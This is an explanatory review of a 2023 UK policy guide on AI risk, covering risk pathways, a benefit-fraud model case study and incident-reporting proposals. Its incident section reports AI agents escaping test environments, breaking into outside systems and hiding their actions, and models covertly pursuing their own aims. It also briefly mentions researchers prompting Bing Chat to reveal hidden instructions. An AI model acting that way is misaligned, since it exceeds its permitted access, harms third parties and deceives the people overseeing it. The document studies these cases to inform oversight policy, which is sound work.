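# Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk: the 2023 CETaS and CLTR guide for UK policymakers

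## The guide and UK AI policy before the Bletchley summit

*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, by Ardi Janjeva, Nikhil Mulani and colleagues, is a 46-page briefing paper on the risks of artificial intelligence and what the British government could do about them. Two British research organisations published it on 2 August 2023, three months before the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) belongs to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is an independent think tank concerned with extreme risks.

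Five people wrote the guide. Janjeva and Rosamund Powell were research associates at CETaS. Jess Whittlestone headed AI policy at CLTR, and Mulani, a former product manager of machine learning software, was working with CLTR on policy for the most advanced models. Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, contributed as a consultant to CLTR. The Turing's Defence and Security Programme supported the research. According to a disclaimer at the front, the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the Turing, so the guide is not official advice even though it carries the national institute's name.

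*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* uses "resilience" to mean the capacity to prevent harm early and to limit the damage when prevention fails. It divides the AI lifecycle into three stages: developers design, train and test a system, people use it, and over the longer term it spreads through society. A risk pathway is a route by which an AI system can come to cause harm, and the guide assigns each pathway to one stage. A policy lever is a specific measure that government could take, such as an incident reporting scheme or a licence. The mitigation hierarchy, adapted from environmental impact assessment, ranks responses to a risk, with avoiding the harm at the top. AI assurance covers the audits, standards and assessments that show others whether they can trust a system. A red line marks a use or action that is off limits to AI under any ordinary circumstances.

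A general-purpose model, or foundation model, is an AI model with many uses. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time.

### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

The guide was meant to improve the policy in the UK Government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023. The white paper contains five principles for AI in every sector. Systems should be safe, secure and robust; they should be suitably open and explainable; they should treat people fairly; someone should be answerable for them; and people should be able to contest the results and obtain redress. Ministers planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators, which already knew their sectors, would apply the principles within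 their remits.

The reasoning was that risk depends on use. The same chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises a long article and when it gives medical advice, and Donelan feared that rigid rules for the technology as a whole would slow its adoption. Ministers expected to legislate when parliamentary time allowed, giving regulators a duty to have "due regard" to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the scheme worked without one. Central government would do the jobs that no single regulator could, such as tracking AI risks across the economy and scanning for new ones.

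On 24 April 2023, the UK Government gave an initial £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which it had announced in March and modelled on the COVID-19 vaccines taskforce. The press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, included safety among the taskforce's purposes but was mostly about growth. The money was for model infrastructure and public service procurement, and the first pilots in public services were to start within six months. Ministers cited research suggesting that broad adoption of these models could triple the rate of productivity growth.

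On 18 June, the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named Hogarth as chair and made safety research in the run-up to a summit the Taskforce's new key focus for the coming months. AI companies had also promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, while in Washington for talks with President Biden. A week earlier, dozens of leading experts had compared the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* stated that the aim was for countries, companies and researchers to agree on ways to assess and monitor the most serious risks. The guide appeared eight weeks after the announcement.

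On 31 August the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The MPs accepted that relying on existing regulators was a sensible start, since new bodies take time to set up, but thought the approach already risked falling behind the technology. They listed twelve challenges, from bias and privacy to the possible threat to human life, and asked for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech that November.

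*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* based much of its case on timing. The coming session of Parliament was the last before a general election, and if ministers did not legislate then, a new law was unlikely before late 2025. By that time, the European Union's AI Act might have become the standard that everyone followed, whatever its merits. The UK still had no general AI law when the summit met.

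The Bletchley summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to identify AI safety risks of shared concern and to build policies in response. The declaration created no legal obligations. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, opened on the second day of the summit. In their response to the consultation on the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers later called the institute the first government-backed organisation of its kind in the world. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which was published in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report.

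### What the authors thought was wrong

The white paper gave priority to not stifling investment, yet by the summer the Prime Minister and his senior colleagues were routinely talking about AI safety in their diplomacy. Janjeva and colleagues call this an "apparent divergence" and attribute it to a lack of clarity and consensus about what the risks of AI are and how to classify them. A clearer account of the risks would then let ministers act on safety without giving up on innovation, because a measure aimed at the source of one risk need not hinder everything else.

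The divergence was real. The Taskforce alone moved from productivity to safety research in eight weeks, and the committee recorded that its new chair had written of a "God-like AI" that could bring about the obsolescence or destruction of the human race. It is less clear that muddled categories were the cause. The white paper classified existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, as high impact but low probability. Sunak told MPs on 4 July that safety evaluations of models could probably begin without legislation, which is consistent with the white paper's reluctance to legislate. The government may equally have had two aims, growth at home and leadership on safety abroad, and found a way to pursue both without a statute. If so, a better taxonomy would have helped less than the authors hoped.

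Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk warned that delay would lead either to widespread harm to individuals and groups, or to fear of AI so widespread that people declined to use it and the country lost its benefits in health, transport and elsewhere. The second warning was well chosen for its audience, since Donelan had written in her foreword to the white paper that households, businesses and public services would hold back without public trust. With it, the guide could present stronger safeguards as a condition of adoption, whereas the white paper had dwelt on their cost.

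A third possibility is that adoption keeps rising while harms stay serious but scattered. The guide gives no probability for either of the other two outcomes, and its main judgement, that the UK was "inadequately resilient", is based on argument and examples rather than any measurement of resilience.

*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* names five barriers to a more unified approach, the first of which is short-term thinking in government. AI policy has to outlast election cycles and keep up with research. Horizon scanning already existed, but the guide calls for closer monitoring of research and development, and some assurance that officials would act on the findings.

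Competition between companies is another barrier. Many firms will set up some AI ethics processes, but a firm has reason to cut corners when responsible development conflicts with its business interests, so the authors want enforcement as well as good intentions. Government is badly placed to provide that enforcement. Industry, officials and academics differ in expertise, vocabulary and organisational culture, and officials who know less than the companies struggle to write rules with any authority. Policymakers also get conflicting advice from experts, who disagree over whether to prioritise present or long-term risks and whether to favour speed or caution.

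The remaining barrier, the general-purpose nature of AI, is the biggest problem for the white paper's sector-based approach. If a hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's credit checker run on the same underlying model, a health regulator can examine the first and a financial regulator the second, but neither is responsible for a flaw introduced during training. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* concludes that sector rules are necessary but not sufficient. It calls for central coordination and for measures that apply when companies develop and first release certain models.

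Ministers acknowledged in the white paper that uses of AI cut across regulators' remits, and proposed the central functions in response. But those functions were for monitoring and support, and did not give anyone authority over how companies built models. The Commons committee had a similar doubt, and suggested that the twelve challenges it had identified might need a stronger central coordinating function.

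### Present harms, extinction and the frontier

Disagreement among experts shaped the guide more than any other barrier. Janjeva and colleagues contrast AI, where experts disagree about the main danger, with climate science, where most experts agree on the danger but argue about what to do. Policymakers faced with this disagreement may delay useful measures or listen to whoever is loudest, often industry.

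The argument is also old. The authors cite Powell's historical research to show that by 1972 experts had identified cut-throat international competition, political misuse, loss of control and uninterpretable systems as concerns. Since then, developers have tended to prefer forecasts and technical fixes to policies that could have made a difference at the time, and people with different worries have mostly failed to form a community.

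*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* sorts risks by where they arise in the AI lifecycle, not by how remote or deadly they are. This puts dangerous capabilities in a new model and racial bias in a police algorithm in the same framework, without asking people worried about one to concede that the other matters more. The guide also distinguishes risks, which people face, from harms, which people experience, and points out that a risk for one community may already be a harm for another. It proposes checks on powerful models before release, which address worries about extinction, and demands that ministers learn from people whom AI has already hurt, which addresses worries about benefit claimants and gig workers.

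The authors state that they do not try to quantify risks or compare them with one another. The guide would therefore be little help to a minister who had to choose which risks to address with one bill and a limited budget.

In June, the organisers of the summit promised to consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". By the time they announced the venue later that summer, in the UK Government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, they had chosen frontier systems as the summit's main subject.

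Critics objected to the summit's narrowed focus and its guest list. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated an open letter to Sunak with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, and complained that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Connected by Data's press release for the letter, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), was dated 30 October, two days before the summit opened.

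Some civil society groups did attend the summit, and the letter calls their involvement "selective and limited", a milder charge than exclusion. In a joint statement, published in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, those who attended called for regulation of harms that researchers had already established. The statement covers software that influences workers' pay and autonomy, automated decisions on social benefits, biometrics in migration and education, and computer vision in medical diagnosis.

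The government called the summit partly because of the scale of frontier AI's potential effects. Its announcement, reposted in Research Connect's *UK to Host World First Summit on Artificial Intelligence Safety in November*, said that frontier models could drive growth and scientific progress but also posed potential safety risks. Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, told the UN General Assembly that the summit would aim to pre-empt those risks, as UN News reported in *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*. Sunak had argued in June that no country could manage the risks alone, which made them a natural subject for an international meeting.

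The white paper suggests a further defence. Under its scheme, existing regulators already covered harms such as biased hiring tools and faulty diagnoses, but none was responsible for frontier models as such. However, the regulators had gained no new powers to deal with these harms, which weakens this defence, and the Commons committee had asked ministers to find out whether they needed any.

The guide partly supports each side. It recommended new measures for frontier models, which the organisers also wanted. It had also urged the government to use the summit to involve academics, civil society and people already harmed by AI, a position close to the critics' complaint.

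### Reception

In September 2023 the law firm CMS published a long summary of the guide on its CMS Law-Now site, covering the risks, levers and global challenges in order without critiquing them. The lawyers' main comment was that the Commons committee had echoed the guide's call to act without delay when it warned that the UK could fall behind other countries on legislation.

The guide also reached students through BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot included it in the governance series of its *AI Safety Fundamentals* and recorded an audio version. The introduction to the recording highlights the mitigation hierarchy and the advice to intervene where a risk first arises, and says that most of the findings apply outside the UK.

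The guide's influence on government is harder to show. No parliamentary or government paper citing it has come to light, though one may exist. The Commons interim report came out four weeks after the guide, but the committee had ordered it printed on 19 July, two weeks before the guide appeared, so the similarity that CMS noticed cannot be the result of borrowing.

Two of the guide's authors, Whittlestone and Avin, had also given evidence to the MPs separately. The committee cites written evidence from Whittlestone and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, on how AI could threaten national security through novel biological or chemical weapons, unintended escalation, or the undermining of nuclear deterrence. It also cites evidence from Avin and several colleagues. Whittlestone's submission, which her employer, CLTR, summarised in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, suggested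 that extreme risks might need more cross-cutting and anticipatory regulation. Parliament therefore had some of the guide's main ideas before the guide existed, and a later policy that resembles them could have come from the earlier evidence, from the guide, or from neither. AISI, for example, fits the guide's call for government to understand advanced models, but ministers had already turned the Taskforce towards safety research in June.

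## How the guide maps AI risks by stage

Janjeva and colleagues described twelve risk pathways, of which four belong to design, training and testing, three to deployment and usage, and five to longer-term deployment and diffusion. They did not intend the list to be exhaustive. They left out risks specific to one sector, such as those from autonomous weapons, and acknowledged that some pathways span more than one stage.

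### Design, training and testing

Privacy risks begin when developers train large models on text from across the internet, some of it personal. Few of the people concerned had a chance to object, and they cannot easily find out what a developer holds about them. In March 2023, long after ChatGPT had been trained, Italy's privacy regulator opened an investigation into OpenAI, arguing among other things that the company had no legal basis for training it on personal data. ChatGPT resumed service in Italy within four weeks, after OpenAI changed how it presented its privacy policy.

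To convey the scale of training, Janjeva and colleagues state that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, had 1.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a petabyte of training data. They cite only a post on the blogging site Medium. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size when it released GPT-4, so the figures are best treated as unconfirmed, though the privacy argument does not depend on them.

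Security weaknesses are the next pathway. Attackers may be able to work out what a model's training data contained, or steal the model itself. Soon after Microsoft launched the Bing Chat assistant, researchers used prompts to make it reveal its developers' hidden instructions, and they found new ways to do so after the first fix. Lindy Cameron, then head of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned that if developers neglected security early on, it would be much harder to add later.

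Training also uses a lot of energy, and the environmental impact grows because developers train and retrain models many times during research. The guide's example is a 2018 study of the Amazon Echo speaker by Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler, which counted the mining, water and carbon dioxide involved in making the device as well as the energy used to train its software. The study therefore illustrates the environmental impact of a whole AI product better than that of training alone.

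The last pathway in this stage combines dangerous capabilities with misalignment. General-purpose models sometimes acquire abilities that their developers did not predict, although some researchers think reports of this are exaggerated. The authors worried about abilities such as cyberattack, weapons development and the manipulation of users. A system is misaligned when what it does differs from what its designer intended, and nobody had a method that could rule this out.

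InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI language model, shows how a mismatch can arise. Its developers fine-tuned it (trained it further on chosen examples) to be helpful, harmless and truthful, but it still gave detailed advice on committing a robbery when a user asked. Researchers suspect that the examples included too few harmful requests. If nearly every question in training is innocent, "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" lead to the same answers, so training cannot distinguish between them. The model may have learned the first rule while its developers thought they had taught it the second. This was a hypothesis about one model, but it explains why good results in training do not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

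### Deployment and usage

Janjeva and colleagues trace accidents to three kinds of failure. In a robustness failure, unfamiliar inputs make a system malfunction, as when a traffic-control system encounters extreme weather and vehicles of a new shape. In a specification failure, the system pursues a goal slightly different from the intended one. For example, traffic lights designed to keep cars moving might leave pedestrians stranded. In an assurance failure, operators cannot properly monitor or control the system while it runs, so they may not notice the other two kinds of failure in time.

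People can use an AI system maliciously even when it works as designed. A model built to find medicines can also help someone look for toxins, because both tasks use knowledge of what harms the body. Developers therefore have to consider what else a system could do, as well as whether it performs its intended task.

Tolerance for error is the least familiar of the three pathways. The risk arises when a public service adopts a commercial method along with its accepted error rate, because mistakes there can do far more harm. An online advertiser profits if a cheap targeted advert makes people 5 to 10 per cent more likely to buy, and at worst someone ignores the advert. A similar algorithm that allocates public services could deny someone the care they need.

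### Longer-term deployment and diffusion

The third stage covers harm that can occur even when no one misuses a system and nothing breaks. As AI spreads, it changes incentives and the balance of power. It may displace workers while the gains go to the systems' owners. The guide gives the example of people, often in poorer countries, who label disturbing material so that developers can make chatbots less toxic. They do this work before release, so the example would fit equally well in stage one.

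Discrimination can result from too much data about a group or too little. Police records contain more about communities that officers have watched closely, so a model trained on those records may rate people from those communities as higher risk. Medical research has concentrated on white patients, so a diagnostic model may miss illness in other patients.

The guide also warns of damage to "epistemic security", a society's ability to make collective decisions based on reliable information. AI can spread falsehoods, distract people from important issues, reinforce echo chambers and imitate the signs of a trustworthy source. In June 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign circulated AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump alongside real ones, which shows that threats to elections can also be domestic.

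Geopolitical instability works much like an arms race. Governments and companies that expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage will take more risks, partly because they fear a rival will move first. Using AI to inform military decisions may also leave leaders less time to calm a crisis than they had in the Cold War.

Wealth and power concentrate through a cycle. A company with capital buys computing power, builds better models, attracts more users and collects more data from them, which improves the next model. Janjeva and colleagues suggest that the resulting imbalance is one reason governments welcome voluntary commitments from AI companies more readily than regulation.

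### Acting where a risk first arises

Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk concludes from this map that policy works best at the point in the lifecycle where a risk first arises. The case for this is strongest for general-purpose models, where one correction by the developer may replace hundreds by hospitals, banks and schools.

The mitigation hierarchy provides a second ordering. In environmental impact assessment, a company planning a road first tries to avoid damaging a habitat, then to limit the damage, then to restore the habitat, and only as a last resort to compensate for the loss.

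The two orderings can differ. Keeping autonomous AI out of a power station's controls is at the top of the hierarchy because it avoids the harm entirely, but that decision is made at the deployment stage. Officials who looked only for the earliest possible intervention could miss this option.

### A benefit-fraud model at each stage

The guide's example of tolerance for error comes from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). New claimants of Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance to live on until their first regular payment. Since 2021 DWP has used a machine learning model to pick out requests that may be fraudulent. The model scores requests for advances, although the guide describes it as scoring new claims. Refusal of an advance does not automatically end the claim.

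The risk begins in training. The model learns from the outcomes of past requests, according to DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. If staff once examined some group more closely than others, they would have found more fraud in it, and a model trained on their decisions could direct them to that group again.

At deployment, the number of honest people a model scores matters as much as its error rate. Suppose a model scores a million requests a year, about as many as the real one does according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, and 2 per cent are fraudulent. If it catches 80 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest requests, it will flag 16,000 fraudulent requests and 49,000 honest ones, so about three in four people flagged will have done nothing wrong. In advertising, that many mistakes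 would waste some adverts, but in a benefits office they would put 49,000 people under suspicion while they waited for money. If staff then mistakenly refused one in twenty of them, 2,450 people would go without the money.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on how common fraud is. Fraud accounts for 2.2 per cent of benefit spending, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), and 6.8 per cent of Universal Credit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Both are shares of money, which may differ from shares of requests. But even if 6.8 per cent of requests were fraudulent, honest people would make up 46 per cent of those flagged.

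DWP has since published a fairness assessment of the real model, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group to staff with how often staff then refused the advance. The clearest problem concerned age. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but the older group's referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal.

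The results for nationality are harder to interpret. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff refused about the same proportion of each group's referrals. By that measure, the model was about equally accurate for both groups. But an honest non-UK national was still more than twice as likely to face a check. DWP also counts every refusal as a correct referral, even when staff refused by mistake.

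Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal analysis from February 2024 had also found disparities by disability and marital status. The IMA, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights, later looked into the treatment of foreign nationals and took no action. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), classified information satisfied it that the model did not use nationality as a risk factor. There could still be a disparity, because other details of a claim can correlate with nationality.

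As safeguards, a member of staff makes every decision without seeing a risk score, and the referrals include some low-risk requests so that staff do not assume guilt. Flagged requests that staff then approved were delayed by a median of one day, though this does not show how long the longest waits were. DWP concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal, but promised to retrain the model. It sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026 (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

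Retraining follows the guide's rule because it corrects the model instead of relying on staff to catch its mistakes. Under the mitigation hierarchy, though, DWP would first decide whether to use the model at all. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refusals. DWP's other controls had prevented much more fraud. The department argues that the model finds fraud about three times as efficiently as random checks, and that demanding evidence from everyone would burden far more honest people. This is a good reason not to check everyone, but it is weaker support for using this model because the model has saved so little.

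The third stage begins when the method spreads. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that in November 2026 DWP was testing another model to select Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making the decisions. If several models are trained on the same historical data, their errors may keep affecting the same people, some of whom may stop claiming money they are entitled to. Assessing one model at a time would not reveal this. A month earlier, an MP had asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The minister replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and UK Parliament's record of the answer does not include those rates.

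### Where the map is weakest

The benefit model shows why stage three is an odd place to put discrimination. Bias often enters through the training data, causes harm when a system is used and deepens as systems spread. The guide acknowledges the role of training data and lists funding for bias-reducing research among the early measures. But the rule that officials should act where a risk arises works only if the map puts each risk in the right place, and anyone who relied on the headings would look for bias too late.

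The guide treats testing mainly as a chance to find dangers before they reach the public, and it places accidents in the deployment stage. Events in 2026 exposed a gap in this mapping, because testing itself affected outsiders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that models under test had reached real outside systems, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. These cases strengthen the argument for early intervention, but they also mean that checks made just before release can come too late.

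The map also deliberately leaves out which risks are worst. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) attempted such a ranking through a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks, each rating severity only for risks within their expertise. The panel included staff of the UK and Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's summary page for the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

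The experts spread their probabilities over five levels of harm. The highest, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, their estimates stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and at 5 per cent or more for all 24. The table shows the stages where the guide would put four of the five most severe risks.

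| Risk in the Delphi study | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards | Closest stage in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Design, training and testing |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Deployment and usage |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | Longer-term diffusion |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Longer-term diffusion |

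Serious risks appear at all three stages of the AI lifecycle, so the stage at which a risk arises doesn't reliably indicate how severe it is. This supports the guide's coverage of the whole lifecycle.

The top five risks practically tied on average severity, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so the study does not settle which should come first. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that experts may have imagined different safeguards. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, though one set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths. The study's broad pattern is more useful. Its experts held governments and developers of general-purpose models most responsible for reducing the risks, and considered the public most exposed to them, which favours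 action early in the lifecycle.

### Acting at the source or adapting

Early action becomes harder as more people can build or copy a capable model. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that governments rely too heavily on controlling what AI can do and who can have it. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. A regulator can supervise three developers closely, but supervising thousands would be impractical and intrusive.

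Safeguards also fail. Some developers release models without any, and a small team that has a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can cheaply remove its safeguards. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. Restricting the leading companies may therefore delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. It can also block good uses. For example, removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

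Bernardi and colleagues compare AI policy with climate policy, in which governments try to cut emissions but also adapt society to the climate change that still happens. The OECD estimates that adaptation receives about 27 per cent of climate finance. For AI, they propose taking a capability as given and asking how society can reduce the damage. Society can make a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the consequences if it succeeds. Against AI-written phishing emails, a company could keep its staff's contact details private, train staff to recognise the messages, and limit what any one stolen password unlocks.

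Janjeva and colleagues have a partial reply, because their later-stage measures already include adaptation. Legal liability discourages harmful uses, training for officials helps them recognise AI's effects, and redistributive taxation could compensate people who lose their jobs. Incident reporting would show where defences are failing. Watermarking, which the guide lists under long-term diffusion, is a less convincing example because it depends on developers building it into their models, and anyone running a modified open-weight model can leave it out.

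Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on developers, so the disagreement is mainly about where governments should put most of their effort. That depends on who controls the source of the risk. DWP trains and runs its own fraud model, so it can correct or withdraw it. General-purpose models are often built by foreign companies that are hard to reach under UK law, and early controls on them may delay harm by only a few months. That delay is useful if hospitals, banks and election officials use it to prepare, so work on adaptation has to start before the controls fail.

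## Recommendations on visibility and good practice

Janjeva and colleagues sort 25 policy levers for government into a grid of three goals and three lifecycle stages. The goals are to give officials better visibility of AI, promote good practice, and set incentives and enforce rules. The nine priority recommendations draw on 12 of the levers, and the numbers in the table show which recommendation each of those 12 belongs to.

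| Stage | Visibility | Good practice | Incentives and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | Model reporting (1); third-party audits; contact with industry bodies | Risk management guidelines; model design standards; privacy-preserving training (4) | AI assurance (7); research funding; licensing or registration (9) |
| Deployment and usage | Incident sharing (2); rewards for finding flaws | Checks before release and monitoring after it (5); public demonstrations and citizens' assemblies | Red lines (8); export controls; legal liability (9) |
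| Longer-term diffusion | Job displacement (3); global AI progress (3); public attitudes (3) | Watermarking and authorship detection (6); competition-law exemptions for safety work; public sector skills | Investment screening; public computing resources; redistributive policies |

Each goal is supposed to support the next. Officials who understand what models can do can recommend good practice with more authority, and agreed good practice gives them a standard to enforce. For example, a licence requiring "adequate testing" would mean little until someone had worked out which tests were adequate.

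Janjeva and colleagues concede that developers often have little incentive to share information, so visibility may itself require enforcement, which the guide puts last in its sequence. Since 2023 the UK has mostly tried to do without such enforcement.

### Reporting models to government

Under the first recommendation, developers would tell government what a model is for, how much computing power they used to train it, how it scored on standard tests and what data they trained it on. They could put this in a model card, a short document released with the model, and officials would keep the cards in a central register. A health regulator examining a diagnostic tool could then look up the general-purpose model it is built on.

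Computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do. The guide warns against relying on such proxies, because future models may learn more with less data and money. Test results are more informative, but a company can report only the abilities it thought to test for. Officials would also have to trust the reported figures unless someone checked them, which is why the grid lists third-party audits alongside model reporting.

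The UK relies on direct testing. AISI, founded at the Bletchley summit, tests new models before and after release, according to Rough's *AI safety* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. Developers give it access voluntarily, since no UK law requires them to.

Testing gives officials better evidence than a form would, because they can see for themselves how a model behaves. But it covers only the models developers agree to share, and it does not give other regulators the routine facts a register would hold. AISI also has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

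### Collecting incidents

The guide's second recommendation is that government systematically collect and analyse AI incidents, including both accidents and deliberate misuse. It proposes following the example of the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit. Someone comparing hundreds of wrongly refused benefit advances might find that they all involve the same AI model or the same kind of claimant, a pattern that an officer who handled only one of them would not see.

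CLTR developed the idea in 2024 with *AI incident reporting*, in which Shaffer Shane noted that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, and that aviation and medicine already had authorities to collect and investigate such reports. The UK's technology department had no up-to-date picture of failures in advanced models, misuse, harm from AI companions, or mistakes in government's own systems, such as wrongly cutting off someone's benefits. Shaffer Shane suggested starting with government systems, because government could require its departments to report mistakes. Officials would also ask regulators where the worst gaps were, and might set up a pilot database.

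By September 2025 CLTR wanted AI companies to have a legal duty to tell government about serious incidents, according to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary of CLTR's later report. In the 2024 paper, reporting was already meant to speed up the response to major incidents. CLTR now also proposed emergency powers that would let government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models in a crisis.

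Events in 2026 made the case more urgent. During an internal test that summer, as Rough recounts, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, broke into the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. In a Cabinet Office announcement on 12 October, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to examine how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, using the regime in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond when AI agents cause an incident, which could spread faster than the emergencies government normally plans for. Ministers left the details for discussion with MPs, technical experts and the operators of essential services.

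A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen. Secondary legislation and consultation would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported.

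This is real progress towards the guide's recommendation, but a cyber security law is a narrow way to carry it out. Such a law is much better suited to an agent that breaks into a hospital's network than to a fraud model that delays honest people's money. CLTR had wanted the second kind of failure to be among the first that government recorded.

Meanwhile, researchers can count only the incidents they can see. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched transcripts that people had posted on X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI systems appeared to covertly pursue their own aims. CLTR's Loss of Control Observatory continued this kind of monitoring. AISI funds the observatory, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards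 and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year.

The AI Incident Database, by contrast, added only 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The two totals differ because the projects look in different places and count different things. Neither total is a rate, so if twice as many people use agents and post about them, the Observatory's count could double even though each agent behaves no worse. Companies have the usage figures and logs that would show whether agents are behaving worse, and this is the best argument for making them report.

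A duty to report could still fail if companies hid near misses for fear of punishment, or sent so many trivial reports that officials overlooked the serious ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found little guidance on who should report what to whom, and noted that nobody had yet implemented AI incident reporting on a wide scale.

### Measuring jobs, progress and attitudes

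The third recommendation is to monitor slower changes, which produce no single incident to report. Government would track job displacement across the economy in real time, follow the pace of AI development worldwide and survey public attitudes.

Job displacement from AI is hard to see in ordinary statistics. A firm that adopts AI may dismiss nobody but stop replacing people who leave, so redundancy figures would not capture the lost jobs. Officials would also need data on hiring, and a way to separate the effect of AI from that of a weak economy. Janjeva and colleagues also want them to look for jobs that survive but get worse. The Office for National Statistics regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, which measures adoption but not what happens to staff.

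To track global progress in AI, the guide suggests bibliometrics (the analysis of research publications) and intelligence from other open sources. These methods work well for universities but less well for companies that keep their best results secret. Government probably learns more about those companies from AISI's direct access to models than it could from counting papers.

Attitudes are the easiest of the three to measure. The guide cites a national survey by the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. When the institutes repeated it in 2025, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent. But a national sample includes few of the people whom AI has harmed most. The guide therefore recommends that officials seek out platform workers managed by algorithms, artists whose work has trained image generators, and the students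 whose exam grades an algorithm lowered in 2020.

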